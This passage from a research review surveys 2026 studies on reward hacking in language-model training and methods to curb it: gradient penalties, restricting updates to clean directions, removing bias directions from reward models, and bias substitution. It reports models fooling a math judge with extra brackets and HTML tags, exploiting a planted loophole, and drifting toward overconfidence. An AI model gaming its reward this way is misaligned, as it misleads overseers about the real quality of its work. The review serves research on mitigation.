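| Training | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
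|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, models learned to fool the GSM8K judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. The gradient penalty did best in every column, although its lead over the KL penalty was under 2 points for the two smaller models on AlpacaFarm.

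Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favor regions that are flat but wrong. The formatting example has this problem. The learned score rises by 0.3 per unit of formatting everywhere, so similar responses never have suspiciously different scores. If training changes only the average amount of formatting, the gradient is also the same everywhere, so penalizing the gradient has no effect.

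The argument can also fail where considered preference changes sharply between similar texts. If the distance between texts is the number of edits, a reward model that correctly gives very different scores to 180 and 400 milligrams of paracetamol would violate the smoothness assumption. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in meaning instead, but the proof covers continuous outputs, not text.

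### Keeping updates on a clean path

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks at the direction of parameter updates instead of the size of the gradient. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a planted loophole that gave high rewards without real solutions. For each weight matrix, they found the main direction of change since the start of training and compared it at steps 20 and 80. In a run without hacking, the average similarity was around 0.8, where 1 means no change in direction. In a hacking run it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

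They then trained a copy briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its weights changed. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update that lay along the top 1, 5 or 10 of these directions. The table shows true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Training | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
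| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| 1 clean direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 clean directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 clean directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The gradient penalty only delayed hacking here, perhaps because the loophole was easy to exploit without reaching a sharp peak.

Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. It covers one model and one kind of loophole, and the true reward is mathematical correctness, not human preference. A model that starts exploiting a loophole is learning something new, so the change in direction could be a result of hacking rather than its cause. They also don't test random directions. That test would show whether the clean directions matter or whether any tight restriction on updates would delay hacking. Restricting each matrix to one direction still leaves thousands of adjustable numbers, because the restriction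 applies only to the matrix's outputs.

### Removing directions from the score

Other researchers edit the reward model instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collect pairs of texts that differ in one property, such as length. They average the difference between the two texts' representations across pairs to get a direction, which they remove from every representation before the reward head scores it.

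Removing the corresponding direction worked fairly well for length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. With 64 candidate responses per prompt, removing the length direction reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04 across five reward models. On math problems, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of top-scoring answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

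Removing a single direction didn't work for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with the user. On questions that the reward models could answer correctly on their own, they sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the agreement direction made them less likely to accept any suggestion, right or wrong. Reward models also favored or penalized the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues argue that these preferences depend too much on context for one direction to capture them.

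Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, remove several directions at once. They built 1,203 pairs of a good response and a "hacked" one with a flaw such as fake authority or missing caveats, covering 13 kinds of flaw. For each reward model, they targeted the three or four kinds it handled worst among the legal and other professional examples. They took the pairs where the reward model preferred the hacked response and averaged the difference in representation for each kind. They then edited the reward head:

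w_new = w − αPw

where Pw is the part of w that lies within the span of those directions and α sets the strength of the edit.

In the detailed results, accuracy on the targeted kinds rose from 62% to 86% on average across eight reward models, although the paper's summary gives a gain of 21.1 points. Fine-tuning on the same examples reached about 70%. Accuracy on the other kinds rose for five models and fell slightly for three. The method needs only about 20 training pairs per kind.

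An α of 1 removes the directions from the reward head w, but Liu and colleagues used values from 1.10 to 2.50, which reverse w's component along them. At 2.50, the reversed component is 1.5 times as large as the original. A reward model that used to favor missing caveats might then favor unnecessary ones. Liu and colleagues didn't train a language model against any edited reward model, so we don't know whether a language model would exploit this.

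They infer that hacking is multidimensional because removing the full directions raised accuracy by 16.7 points, while removing only the style-related part lowered it by 0.8 and removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3. But this pattern could arise even if each kind of hacking had a single direction v. Removing v changes the score gap between two responses by (w·v)(v·Δ), where Δ is the difference between their representations. If v is the sum of two parts, this product contains cross terms that are absent when only one part is removed.

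Liu and colleagues also report that the directions aligned more closely with w when they used only pairs that fooled the reward model. Some of this increase was inevitable, because a pair fools the reward model only if the difference between its representations points partly along w.

### Moving the problem to another feature

Removing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a leading reward model, with and without a length penalty. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the strongest penalty.

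| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a test that used only those would have missed the damage.

For example, suppose the learned score is 0.3b + 0.2c, where c is how confident a response sounds, and the two features vary independently and equally in the original model's responses. If developers remove b from the score but allow the same KL divergence, the shift toward confidence becomes 1.8 times as large. But if they keep the strength of the KL penalty fixed, the shift toward confidence stays the same. Substitution then requires the features to be linked, for example because shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt.

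Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of texts can always distinguish a successful fix from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the test includes the true scores. Whether a fix succeeds also depends on which language model developers train and what text it then produces. They reviewed 30 published studies of bias removal, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that the problem had moved. When they retested the method from *One Bias After Another* by selecting high-scoring responses, it improved results for four of five reward models and worsened them for the fifth.

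### Is hacking itself low-dimensional?

These experiments concern three different spaces:

| Space | One point in it | Use in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | A response, described by features such as quality and formatting | Ackermann and colleagues assume that nearby responses have similar true scores |
| Representations | The vector φ that a network computes for a response | Fein and colleagues and Liu and colleagues remove directions that affect the score |
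| Parameter updates | A change to the language model's weights | Deng and colleagues keep updates within a few clean directions |

Something that is low-dimensional in one space may not be low-dimensional in another. Moving along one direction in parameter space can change a model's responses in many ways, and Fein and colleagues found that some reward models represent a single bias along several directions.

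Only movement along w changes the score at the final layer of a reward model, so hacking there is one-dimensional by design. A more useful measure is the number of directions developers would have to find and remove to stop hacks they haven't seen.

Some results suggest that different hacks have something in common. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that adjusting a language model's representations along directions found in coding tasks also reduced hacking in natural-language tasks. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses directions associated with shortcuts in the training signal to discourage hacking during reinforcement learning. But both papers concern directions in the language model that does the hacking. Those directions may be simpler than the set of errors in a reward model, because a language model could have one direction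 for "exploit the test" and still find hundreds of different exploits.

Results for reward models are less encouraging. Sycophancy was hard to remove, the length penalty led to overconfidence, and Liu and colleagues' edits changed accuracy much less on kinds of hack the edits didn't target.

If a few directions did cover most hacks, developers could find them from a modest number of examples, monitor them during training and remove them without retraining the reward model. They would still need to know when a direction was harmful. In the formatting example, hacking involves only one feature, but nothing in the learned score or the original data shows that too much of it is bad. Removing formatting from the score would stop the hacking, but it would also stop rewarding the small amount that helps.

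Researchers could test whether reward hacking is low-dimensional by finding the directions for some kinds of hack, removing them from the reward model, and training a language model against the edited version. People would check the highest-scoring responses for new kinds of hack, and the researchers would then remove those directions too and repeat the process. If hacking is low-dimensional, new directions should become rare after a few rounds, and true quality should hold up under longer training. If new directions kept appearing at the same rate, removing them would only change which errors the language model exploited.
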